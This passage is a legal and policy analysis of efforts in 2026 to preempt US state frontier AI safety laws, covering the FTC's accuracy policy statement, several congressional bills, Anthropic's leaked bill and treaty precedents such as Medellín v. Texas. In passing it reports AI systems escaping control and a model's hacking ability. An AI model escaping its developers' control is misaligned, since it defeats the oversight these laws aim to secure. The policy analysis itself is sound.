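### The FTC's deception theory

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The order gave the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, until March 11, 2026, to explain when that section preempts state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". In March TechFreedom (2026) reminded the agency of a 2019 order in which Trump told agencies to treat such guidance as nonbinding and to seek public input on it where appropriate. On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to publish a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for comment.

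The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems are meant to give the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources, and that consumers reasonably rely on this. In its view, a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal deceives consumers, even if it does so to comply with state law. A state law that requires such deception, it reasons, conflicts with Section 5 of the FTC Act and is preempted to that extent. The FTC concedes that the act does not expressly preempt anything. It also exempts ordinary errors, such as facts a model makes up by accident, because the company has not secretly steered the system toward another goal.

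The FTC's main example is Colorado. Its announcement (FTC, 2026) refers to the state's original AI Act, but according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft policy statement also covers the replacement that Governor Polis signed in May. The FTC objects that developers could still be liable when customers use their products to discriminate.

Suppose a landlord buys software that ranks applicants by how likely they are to pay the rent. To reduce its legal risk in Colorado, the developer adjusts the rankings so that applicants of different races succeed at more similar rates. The landlord expects the most accurate prediction available and does not know about the adjustment. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the landlord.

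But the developer could tell the landlord that it adjusts its rankings. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability through disclosure if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect. A developer that meets this standard can obey both Colorado law and Section 5, so the FTC would have to argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might claim that the law pushes developers toward changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is much less certain than the claim that a state requires companies to lie.

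### Objections to the FTC's draft

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, asked the FTC not to adopt the statement. They argue that AI models have no neutral output for a state law to distort, because developers shape a model's answers at every stage, from choosing training data to teaching it which answers people prefer. They also argue that only Congress or the courts can decide whether Section 5 preempts a state law.

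A joint comment by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, disputes the draft's legal authority. In the only preemption case the FTC cites, the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on the finances of gas pipelines. Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over interstate gas rates and facilities, but nothing in Section 5 gives the FTC comparable control over AI. The groups also cite the FCC's attempt to enforce the principles of its 2005 policy statement on internet freedom against the cable company Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010, holding that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

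The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) adds that courts decide preemption by comparing a particular state law with a particular federal one. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court did not defer to the Food and Drug Administration's assertion that its approval of a drug label blocked lawsuits under state law. A federal appeals court also ruled against the FTC in 1990, striking down a formal rule the agency had issued the year before to stop states from enforcing certain restrictions on optometrists. The court held that Section 5 does not clearly apply to a state acting as a government. A policy statement has less legal force than a formal rule.

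Both sides lack evidence about what consumers expect. The FTC's theory depends on people expecting accuracy above all else. The ACLU cites a survey in which 91% of British adults said AI systems should treat people fairly, but that measures what people want from AI, not what they think they are getting.

Some critics share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, agree that a patchwork of state rules is harmful, but they object that the FTC would have to judge whether a company had described its model's ideology honestly. They consider this a violation of the First Amendment and expect future administrations to use the same power for their own ends. They want Congress to set the rules. Sayyed (2026), in comments hosted by TechFreedom, supports the draft's less controversial point that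 AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The FTC has already acted against companies that made false claims about how well their AI worked, and it can keep doing so without preempting any state law.

On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed. Adopting it would not change Colorado's law. A judge would decide whether the two laws conflict only after the FTC sued a company for deception and the company answered that Colorado required what it did. In the meantime, companies might comply less fully with state law to avoid an FTC investigation. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) accuses the agency of trying to achieve that.

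### Which of these could reach a frontier safety law

The FTC's theory is designed for anti-discrimination laws, which can give developers a reason to change a model's outputs. The frontier laws mostly require disclosure instead. Public Knowledge and its co-authors point out that transparency rules give the public more accurate information, which is the opposite of deception.

The frontier laws affect outputs only indirectly, by holding developers to their own safety frameworks, which might, for instance, commit them to block requests for help with making a pathogen. An open refusal doesn't mislead the user, and the developer's commitment to refuse is public. According to the ACLU, the FTC also accepts in its draft that consumers do not expect a model to produce content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. The attorneys general note that several major developers already try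 to block help with weapons of mass destruction. The FTC could use Section 5 against a developer that lied in its framework, but that would reinforce SB 53, which also prohibits such lies.

An FCC standard would cover the right subject, but the FCC would need a new statute from Congress to impose one. Congress could instead displace the state laws directly.

The administration's remaining option is to put conditions on federal funding. A funding condition does not require any conflict between state and federal law, so the administration can use it against a safety law as easily as against an anti-discrimination law. The Commerce Department could put SB 53 on its list as a law that compels disclosure. But SB 53 would still be valid, and California could either keep enforcing it and give up the money, or sue, with a good chance of winning.

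Missouri's experience suggests that the pressure is greater on states that have not yet acted. Michigan, where legislators have proposed a frontier bill, received a BEAD allocation of about $1.56 billion. If Michigan's share matches the national average, about $800 million of that would be non-deployment money. Risking that sum would certainly hurt a Michigan legislator politically, while the benefit of adding a fourth frontier law to three that already bind the same companies is uncertain. If the Commerce Department ever publishes its list with SB 53 on it, the condition is more likely to stop new frontier laws than to undo the existing ones.

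## The 2026 federal bills and which state laws would survive them

The December 2025 executive order also required two White House advisers to write a legislative proposal that would preempt state AI laws. In recommendations published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it described as an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over how their own agencies use AI.

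The recommendations also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI. Following them would have displaced the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws without replacing them with a federal safety regulator, much as the failed moratorium would have done. The bills members of Congress have written since then either combine preemption with federal safety rules or leave stronger state laws in force.

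### The June draft and SB 53

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

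For three years, the draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." In return, it would have created federal versions of the duties in the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports closely track California's SB 53, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The draft also went further than California by requiring large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private auditor, within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

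Accounts differ on whether the draft would have preempted SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the state frontier laws would be "federalized" and named a different California law, AB 2013 on training data, as one that would be preempted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also singles out the training data law. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the wording could preempt all three frontier laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to affect those laws most.

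The draft's text supports DLA Piper's reading. It defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether the model meets safety thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they do this and to follow what they wrote. Because SB 53 applies only to AI developers, the draft's exception for general laws would not have covered it. The clause gives no basis for treating SB 53 differently from AB 2013. "Federalized" is a fair description of the policy, since Congress would have copied much of SB 53 into federal law, but California could no longer have enforced its own version.

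Parts of SB 53 might still have survived. The draft had an exception for "post-deployment activities", which could have covered reports about a model already on the market. The exception would not have covered an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began during testing. SB 53's whistleblower rules govern how companies treat their employees, so a court might not have counted them as regulating development.

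The larger objection to the draft was that it would have blocked many other laws. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court did not let California get around a federal law on slaughterhouses by writing its rule as a ban on selling meat. Under that approach, the draft would almost certainly have blocked a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have blocked state chatbot laws that protect children, if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

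Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft put state child safety rules at risk and included none of its own.

### The narrower ceiling in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the three-year limit, so its preemption would be permanent, but it covers fewer subjects. Section 9 bars any state requirement on third-party auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers."

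The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. Most other state AI laws would survive, including AB 2013, which requires disclosure about training data but not in connection with catastrophic risk. The bill also protects general laws, laws on the use of AI by businesses and individuals, child safety laws, and rules for state agencies. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach could probably continue, because it relies on general laws.

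Even the three targeted laws would partly survive. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably stand, because the auditing and reporting clauses cover outside assessors and what a developer tells a government, not what an employee may say without being fired. Those protections matter because the FRONTIER Act has none of its own, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* lists among the bill's main defects.

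The clause preempts state duties to publish, audit and report, but it does not mention state limits on the models themselves. New York's original ban on deploying a model that creates an "unreasonable" risk was not a duty to publish, audit or report, so it could survive even though the milder law that replaced it would not. A developer could still argue that such a ban is preempted as an obstacle to Congress's purposes.

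The preemption of state incident-reporting laws is broader than the federal rules that would replace them. Only frontier developers would have to report incidents under federal law, but the clause bars states from requiring reports on "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. A state might therefore be unable to make the developer of a smaller chatbot report harm to adults. A court could avoid that result by relying on the paragraph's heading in the bill, which refers to "frontier AI".

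States would get a lot in return. The state laws require a report on stolen model weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to report either event even if no one was hurt, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each day it continues. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue developers under the federal law, although a federal suit over the same violation would take priority.

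The bill also counts a company as a large developer if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. This would cover well-funded laboratories that fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models become cheap enough for smaller companies to train, only Congress could extend the rules to those companies.

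### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act contains a test of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each.

Suppose developers expect a model to produce $50 billion in benefits, and it has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people. If a life is worth $13 million, close to the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss is 1% of $1.3 trillion, or $13 billion. The model passes because its benefits exceed that loss. It would fail if the risk were the same but the benefits were only $10 billion.

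The bill's definition allows an evaluator to put a price on lives but does not require it, and an evaluator might refuse to accept a 1% chance of so many deaths. The definition sets no maximum probability, so a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. The test also does not require a developer to take every worthwhile precaution. If a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk of the first model, the developer could leave it out and still pass, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

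The definition does not specify whose benefits count. They could include the developer's profits, savings for its customers, medical discoveries or military advantage, and they could go to Americans or foreigners. The range of harms is much narrower, because the bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does and leaves out smaller harms, even if they add up across many incidents. An evaluator could therefore weigh all of a model's benefits against only some of its harms. The bill refers simply to "people", so the victims need not be American, and a pandemic that began abroad would count. But the bill gives foreign governments no role in weighing the risks and benefits.

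The independent verifiers would apply the test first. Each "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess it at least every six months. Smaller developers would not face the test and would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would supervise the verifiers and approve their methods before licensing them. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out not to meet the test, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. These powers could shape how the industry weighs benefits against risks, although Congress would have left the hardest parts of that judgment undefined.

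A developer would not break the law just by failing the test. It would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. The listed penalties apply to refusing access or missing a report, not to leaving a risk in place. Bullock found the same gap in the June draft. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules might close the gap, but a developer could challenge any rule that went beyond the statute.

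The commerce secretary would have a stronger power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The suspension could last up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day. The secretary would not weigh the model's benefits in this decision. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending", and a court could read that as covering almost any material risk from a model already in use. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same ground by other means, such as the export controls that the administration used against Anthropic in June.

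### Anthropic's bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) finds that the bill, much like the FRONTIER Act, would preempt state frontier laws while protecting child safety laws. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) lists the same three subjects: public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting.

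According to Hashim, Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This would rule out a state ban like New York's original one, which the FRONTIER Act leaves room for.

The federal powers the bill offers in return are weaker. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Independent evaluators would register with the department but would not need a license, and the department could never set standards for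 them.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and said the company had been advocating them since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). There is a case for making the government prove its claims before an independent judge, especially for a company that had recently lost access to foreign customers because of export controls. Hashim also praises the bill's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But a judge with no technical staff would have to decide quickly whether a model was about to cause a catastrophe, and developers would face little federal control until the judge ruled. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

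### The November bills

By late November, the main Democratic proposals had shifted from limiting how strict state laws could be to setting a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, dated November 19, would let states keep stronger laws. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model and would also leave stronger state laws in place.

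The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is still an outline. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy notes that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford add that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties.

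Under Trahan's November revision, the federal government could block a dangerous model, but the same three writers find that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. If the revision keeps July's test of benefits against risks, the test would therefore still guide evaluators rather than bind every developer. The floor would matter more in practice, because a state that thought the test too permissive could adopt a stricter one.

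### A stricter state audit under each proposal

Suppose Michigan passed a law requiring every large frontier developer to be audited yearly by a firm the state selects. The auditor would judge whether the company's safety framework is adequate, not just whether the company follows it, and would publish its full conclusions. For most developers, this would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, in which the company chooses the auditor and the auditor only checks compliance.

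| Proposal | State frontier laws | What it offers in return | Michigan's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Barred | No new AI regulator | Preempted |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Suspended for three years | Frameworks, reports, licensed auditors | Mostly suspended for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Barred on transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, plus emergency orders | Preempted |
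| Anthropic's bill, October | Barred on the same three subjects | Registered evaluators, court orders to block models | Preempted |
| FRONTIER Act revision, November | Stronger laws survive | Evaluations and power to block models | Survives |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger laws survive | Federal approval before release | Survives |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Stronger laws survive | Frameworks, reports, evaluators inside companies | Survives |

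Under the June draft, Michigan could perhaps have kept the part of its audit covering how companies sell and monitor models after release. The rest covers decisions companies make before release, so Michigan could not have enforced it until the three years ended.

The July text preempts the audit by name, but the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it covers laws that states have already passed. Congress could remove that doubt by deleting the word. If a "new" obligation is one that federal law does not already impose, the text would preempt Michigan's stricter audit and any parts of Illinois's audit that go beyond the federal one. If it means an obligation that a state creates after Congress acts, Illinois could keep its 2026 law, but a later Michigan law would be invalid. The first reading is more likely, because the clause forbids states to "enforce" laws as well as to adopt them,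 and the sponsors' summary names the Illinois law as a target.

Under any of the November proposals, a developer would have to satisfy both Michigan and the federal government. The two audits would overlap, so a company might reasonably object to paying for the same work twice. The federal regulator could reduce the cost by accepting one audit that met both sets of rules.

### Preempting before federal rules exist

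Preemption under the July bill would begin on enactment, but most of the bill's federal duties would begin later. If it became law on March 1, 2027, the three states would lose the power to enforce their framework, audit and reporting rules that day. The Commerce Department would have until August 28, 2027, to set up a system for incident reports and to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers would not have to publish federal frameworks or hire compliance auditors until March 1, 2028.

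The test of benefits against risks would come last. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the department licenses the first one able to do the work. If the department took its full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then issued a license immediately, the deadline would be in late August 2028.

The gap would matter most for incidents. Suppose thieves copied a model's weights in May 2027 and nobody was in immediate danger. The company could not yet report the theft through the federal system, and no state could require a report. Some federal rules would apply from the start, including the commerce secretary's emergency powers and the duties to publish a report with each new model and to tell the police within 24 hours about an incident that threatens death or serious injury. But the secretary would have to learn about a dangerous model without the regular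 reports that the bill relies on.

These dates also depend on the department meeting its deadlines. It missed both of its March 2026 deadlines under the December executive order. If it missed its deadlines under the FRONTIER Act, the state laws would remain preempted while companies waited for the federal system.

Bullock's main concern about timing is that the June draft would have blocked new state laws from 2027 through 2029, when he expects models to be more dangerous and voters more willing to accept strict rules. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress, so he fears "locking in a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework". The July bill would preempt state laws on fewer subjects, but permanently, so his concern applies more strongly to transparency, audits and incident reports.

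He sees weaknesses in the state laws. He notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and he expects Illinois's auditors to compete for customers by being lenient. The federal government has far more expertise and could write detailed rules that a state agency could not. He would accept a "one-to-one" trade in which Congress replaced state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects, and he thinks most safety advocates would support it or at least stop opposing it.

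The sponsors moved toward that trade in July. Trahan's office says the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies." Obernolte argued that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the United States ahead in AI. According to the bill's summary, it would set uniform standards in place of a patchwork. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had criticized the June draft, but Capitol Releases quoted Purser praising the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions." Purser was much less impressed by Anthropic's version, telling Hashim that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time."

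The sponsors' reply addresses how much state law the bill preempts, but it does not justify preempting that law before the federal replacement is ready. The best argument for doing so is that companies should not have to build separate compliance systems for three states when those systems will soon be obsolete. That argument was stronger before the states acted. Developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect before the next Congress meets, so leaving all three in force for another year would add little cost.

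Congress could instead preempt each state duty on the day the matching federal duty takes effect. State incident reports would end when the federal system opened, and state audits would end when federal audits began. If the department missed a deadline, the state law would stay in force, which would give AI companies a reason to press the department to finish its work. A federal floor would largely avoid the problem because it would leave state laws in force. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, but the state laws would apply in the meantime.

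### Prospects after the elections

None of these bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending before two House committees, with no action since the day Obernolte introduced it. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November.

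Trump remains president after the elections and can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and most bills still need votes from both parties to pass the Senate. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would give the president federal safety rules but not the single national standard that the administration has sought since 2025. A ceiling, which would block stronger state laws, would need votes from Democrats, whose leading proposals now protect those laws.

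The bargaining has moved in the states' favor. In June, Trahan accepted a freeze on every state law that specifically regulated AI development. In July, the ceiling covered three subjects, and by November Trahan's revision had no ceiling. Hashim attributes the change in the political climate to a summer in which AI systems escaped control and employees warned of disaster. With three state laws in force, a weak federal replacement will also be harder to defend, because opponents can point to specific protections that people would lose.

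That shift makes a broad moratorium less likely, but a floor still lacks the Republican votes it needs. Maloy is the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan's revision gives up the preemption that Obernolte spent months seeking. The most plausible compromise is probably a narrow ceiling that takes effect only as federal rules do, though Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to preemption even in July's narrower form. Unless the parties agree on something similar, the state laws will still be the country's only binding frontier safety rules in 2027.

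## How US international commitments are made and when they bind the states

No federal statute limits how much catastrophic risk an American AI developer may take, so a president who promised other governments such a limit would need the promise itself to have legal force at home. Some international commitments have that force and override state law, while others have no domestic legal effect. Which kind a commitment is depends on who in Washington approved it and how it is worded.

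### Four forms of commitment

The Constitution describes only one form of international agreement, the treaty, which the president makes with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, cites an estimate that more than 90% of the country's binding international agreements are executive agreements, which do not need that vote.

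| Form | Who must consent | Who can end it | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president | Overrides it if self-executing; otherwise only after Congress passes a statute |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority of both houses | President, unless Congress has restricted this | Same as a treaty |
| Agreement by the president alone | President | President | Overrides it only on a few subjects, such as settling claims |
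| Political commitment | President | President | None |

A treaty is self-executing if courts apply it as federal law as soon as the president ratifies it. It then ranks with federal statutes and overrides conflicting state law. A treaty that is not self-executing binds the United States under international law, but state law stays in force until Congress passes a statute to implement the treaty. The Senate can declare that a treaty is not self-executing, as it did for the main articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights when it consented to that treaty in 1992. Lower courts have also said that the government cannot spend federal money or punish people under a treaty without a statute.

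Congress can approve an international agreement through ordinary legislation, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Under the Senate's usual rules, this requires 60 senators instead of the 67 needed for a treaty, but it also requires a majority of the House. No court has settled which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties.

When presidents make international agreements alone, they rely on their own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognize foreign governments. These agreements can override state law on some subjects, but courts have ranked them below federal statutes on matters the Constitution assigns to Congress. A president can also make agreements under a treaty the Senate has approved, but the Senate has approved no treaty on frontier AI.

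A political commitment, such as a summit declaration, creates no legal duty at home or abroad. It can still carry political weight, as did the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which 35 countries made promises about borders and human rights. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress the text of nonbinding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy. Documents that rest on military or intelligence authority are exempt, so a president could still make some promises about AI without telling Congress.

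The State Department has a list of factors for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement. Two of them are whether the agreement involves risks "affecting the nation as a whole" and whether it is "intended to affect state laws". Both would favor using a treaty to limit frontier AI risk. But a president who wanted to avoid the Senate could emphasize another factor, the need for a quick agreement.

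Presidents can usually leave any of these commitments without asking Congress. Congress often took part in ending treaties in the 19th century, but presidents have mostly acted alone since the 1930s. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. In opinions that do not bind the courts, the Justice Department concluded in 2018 that the president could leave NAFTA without Congress's approval, and claimed in 2020 that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before a president left a treaty.

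A statute is harder to undo because the president can leave an agreement but cannot repeal a law that Congress passed to carry it out. Congress can pass a later statute that overrides a treaty inside the United States, but the country would then break its promise to the other government, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains.

### Medellín v. Texas

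In June 1993 José Ernesto Medellín and other gang members raped and murdered two teenage girls in Houston. Medellín was a Mexican national, so the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969, gave him the right to have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest. The police never informed him of this right. A Texas court sentenced him to death. He did not raise the violation until after his first appeal had failed, and Texas courts ruled that this was too late.

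Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between countries. In 2004 the court ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican nationals, including Medellín. It ordered "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, even where state rules barred their claims for being raised too late.

In a memorandum of February 28, 2005, President George W. Bush wrote that the United States would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later his administration gave notice that it was leaving the protocol under which Mexico had sued.

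The Texas courts still refused to reopen the case. Ted Cruz, then the state's solicitor general, defended that refusal before the Supreme Court in October 2007, almost 18 years before he led the Senate effort to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The justices ruled 6–3 for Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

All nine justices agreed that international law obliged the United States to comply, but the majority held that this obligation did not bind Texas. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts read those words as a promise that Congress and the president would act later, not as an instruction to judges. The Charter's only remedy for a country that fails to comply is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts added that nobody in the case had identified any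 country whose courts treated such rulings as automatically binding.

Bush's memorandum did not bind Texas either. The Court used a standard test under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action contradicts Congress's will. The Court put Bush's order in the weakest category because the Senate had approved these treaties on the understanding that they would not become domestic law on their own. Roberts wrote that turning such a treaty into domestic law "falls to Congress". A president may press a state to comply by political and diplomatic means but cannot order it to.

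The federal government had taken a similar view a decade earlier. In 1998 the International Court of Justice told the United States to do everything it could to delay Virginia's execution of Angel Breard, a citizen of Paraguay. The secretary of state wrote to Virginia's governor asking for a delay. Government lawyers then told the Supreme Court that the federal measures available included "only persuasion", not "legal compulsion". Virginia went ahead with the execution.

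Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the treaties bound Texas and worried about roughly 70 other treaties with similar wording. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the majority's result but urged Texas to comply voluntarily, since a hearing would burden the state little. Oklahoma had complied voluntarily in 2004, when its courts halted the execution of another of the 51 prisoners and its governor commuted his sentence, citing the treaty. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

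### What Congress can do with a treaty

In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can expand what Congress may regulate. In 1914 and 1915, two federal courts had struck down federal limits on hunting migratory birds, reasoning that the Constitution left wildlife to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. The Court upheld the statute because, even if Congress could not have protected the birds before, it could do so to fulfill a valid treaty.

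*Holland* matters less for regulating AI than it did for protecting migratory birds. Congress can already regulate companies that sell AI models across state lines, so it could impose a national risk limit without a treaty. The case would help mainly where that power is less certain, for instance over a model that a university builds for its own research and never sells.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows that the Court can narrow such a statute without overruling *Holland*. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of a woman who had had an affair with Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty aimed at armies and terrorists.

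Bond asked the justices to overturn or limit *Holland*. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas were willing to reject that decision's reasoning, but the majority avoided the question. It presumed that Congress had not meant to take over the prosecution of local crimes, which states normally handle, and held that the statute did not cover what Bond had done. According to Mulligan, courts can therefore use principles of federalism to resolve ambiguities in a statute that carries out a treaty.

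For AI, *Bond* matters mostly for how Congress drafts the statute. Training a frontier model is very different from a neighborhood poisoning, so a court would have little reason to doubt that Congress meant to regulate the training. But if the statute did not address state safety laws, California could cite *Bond* to argue that Congress had left them in place.

### When state law interferes with diplomacy

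Massachusetts lost *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) because the Supreme Court found that its law on trade with Burma interfered in three ways with sanctions Congress passed three months later. Congress had let the president suspend the federal sanctions, but the state sanctions had no end date. Congress had limited the economic pressure on Burma, but the state penalized business that federal law allowed. Congress had also told the president to work out a joint strategy with other countries, some of which were formally protesting the Massachusetts law.

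A lower court had also struck the law down for intruding on the federal government's power over foreign affairs, but the Supreme Court did not rely on that ground. *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* (Spiro, 2000) describes the ruling as narrow. *Crosby* would therefore help a president against SB 53 only if Congress passed a similar statute on AI diplomacy.

The Court went further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). In 1999 California ordered insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because many families did not know which company had insured their relatives. In July 2000, according to FindLaw, President Bill Clinton signed an executive agreement with Germany on claims from that era. Germany agreed to set up a compensation fund, and the United States promised to try to persuade the states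 to respect it.

The agreement did not expressly forbid state disclosure laws, but the Court struck down California's by 5 votes to 4. Justice David Souter wrote that the state's threat to take away insurers' licenses undercut the president's diplomatic discretion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *High Court Strikes Down Calif. Holocaust Law*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that California's law should stand because no executive agreement or other formal statement of foreign policy expressed disapproval of such laws.

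*Garamendi* is the most useful precedent for a president who wants to displace SB 53 without Congress. Like SB 53, the law in that case was a California law that required companies to disclose information, and the president's policy prevailed over it without a treaty or an overriding statute. The White House's March 2026 recommendations described AI development as a matter of foreign policy and national security, which would fit an argument based on this case.

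But *Medellín* later limited the precedent. Roberts described the power to settle claims as narrow and traced it to a practice that Congress had accepted for 200 years. Presidents have no comparable history of using agreements with other countries to set safety rules for American companies. The Court in *Garamendi* also thought California had a weak interest in insurance policies sold in Europe decades earlier, and the state has a much stronger interest in preventing mass casualties among its residents.

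### A risk ceiling agreed with China or the European Union

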